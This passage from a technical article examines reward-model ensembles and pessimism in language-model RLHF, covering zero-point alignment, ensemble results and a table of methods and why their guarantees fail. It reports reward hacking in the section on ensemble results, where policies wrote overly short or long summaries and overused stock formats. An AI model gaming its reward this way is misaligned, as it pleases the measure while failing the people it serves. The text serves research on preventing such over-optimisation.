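|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 / 0 | −4 / 1.0 | −2 / 3.0 |
| 2 | 2 / 0 | 2.8 / 0.8 | 1 / −1.0 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Lowest | −5 / 0 | −4 / 0.8 | −2 / −1.0 |

All three models rate A about one point above the reference answer, but they disagree widely about B, so a pessimist should choose A. Ranking the answers by their lowest lead over the reference does select A, but using their lowest raw score selects B. Model 1 has the lowest zero point, so it supplies every minimum and the other two models have no influence. It is also the only model that rates B above A. On another prompt, a different model might dominate.

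Averaging the scores avoids this problem because shifts add the same amount to every answer's average, but an average is not pessimistic. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement brings the problem back. If we subtract half the variance from the mean, raw scores again favour B and leads again favour A.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, identified this problem and changed how they trained the reward models. To the usual loss they added a small multiple of

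$$\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

which pushes the scores of the two answers in each pair to sum to zero. The hidden reference is then a coin flip between the two compared answers. On new prompts, the zero points agree only as far as this training generalises. Subtracting the score of an actual reference answer aligns them on any prompt, but somebody has to supply that answer.

Even with aligned zero points, taking the minimum over reward models separately for each answer is not relative pessimism. Suppose a reference gives answers A and B equally often. Model 1 scores them 1 and −1, and model 2 scores them −1 and 1, so the reference averages zero under both. The minimum for each answer is −1, so the reference scores −1 instead of zero. A policy that always gives a third answer, scored at −0.5 by both models, then looks better than the reference, although it is worse under each model. Averaging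 a policy's scores under each model before taking the minimum would avoid this error.

### What ensembles achieved

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic tests of ensembles against over-optimisation in language models, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. With best-of-$n$ sampling, taking the minimum of the five scores and penalising their variance both prevented over-optimisation. The final score was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

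With PPO, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. The five models shared one pretrained network and one dataset. This may have kept their zero points close together, but it also made them likely to share errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied those shared errors. Their reward models were about equally accurate on data like the training set, but two models pretrained from different seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. Taking the minimum score did worse than the other ways of combining scores, including the plain average.

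Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Summarization models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the assistant overused a few stock formats. All the reward models made the same mistakes, so the true reward lay outside the set, and pessimism over the set could not recover it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this for averaged ensembles. As the ensemble grows, unbiased errors cancel out but a shared bias remains, and the policy converges to the one that suits the biased reward.

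Subtracting a reference helps with a shared bias only if the bias affects both policies equally. If every reward model scores long answers too high, the error cancels while the new policy's answers are the same length as the reference's, but returns when training makes them longer.

Eisenstein and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that calculate an uncertainty set from the data, including AdvPO. Such sets account for the limited number of comparisons but not for gaps in what the network learned in pretraining.

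### What is left of the guarantee

None of the trained models comes with the proven floor, and the reasons differ from method to method.

| Method | Reference whose reward is subtracted | Why the floor may fail | Tested against the other form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Preferred answers | KL anchor is a different policy; the swap may fail for neural networks | No |
| AdvPO | Preferred answers | KL anchor is a different policy; only the last layer counts as uncertain | Yes, on two datasets |
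| PET | Starting model after supervised fine-tuning | The reward function comes first, so ties can go to untested answers | No |
| Penalty on distance from the starting model's answers | None | The starting model pays a penalty too | No |
| Ensemble minimum | None, or the average of the compared answers | Separate worst case for each answer; shared errors | No |

With language models, unlike most offline problems, people can compare the new model's answers with the reference's before deploying it. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 points. This test can catch a policy that is clearly worse than the reference on ordinary prompts, whichever objective produced it, but it can easily miss failures on rare prompts.
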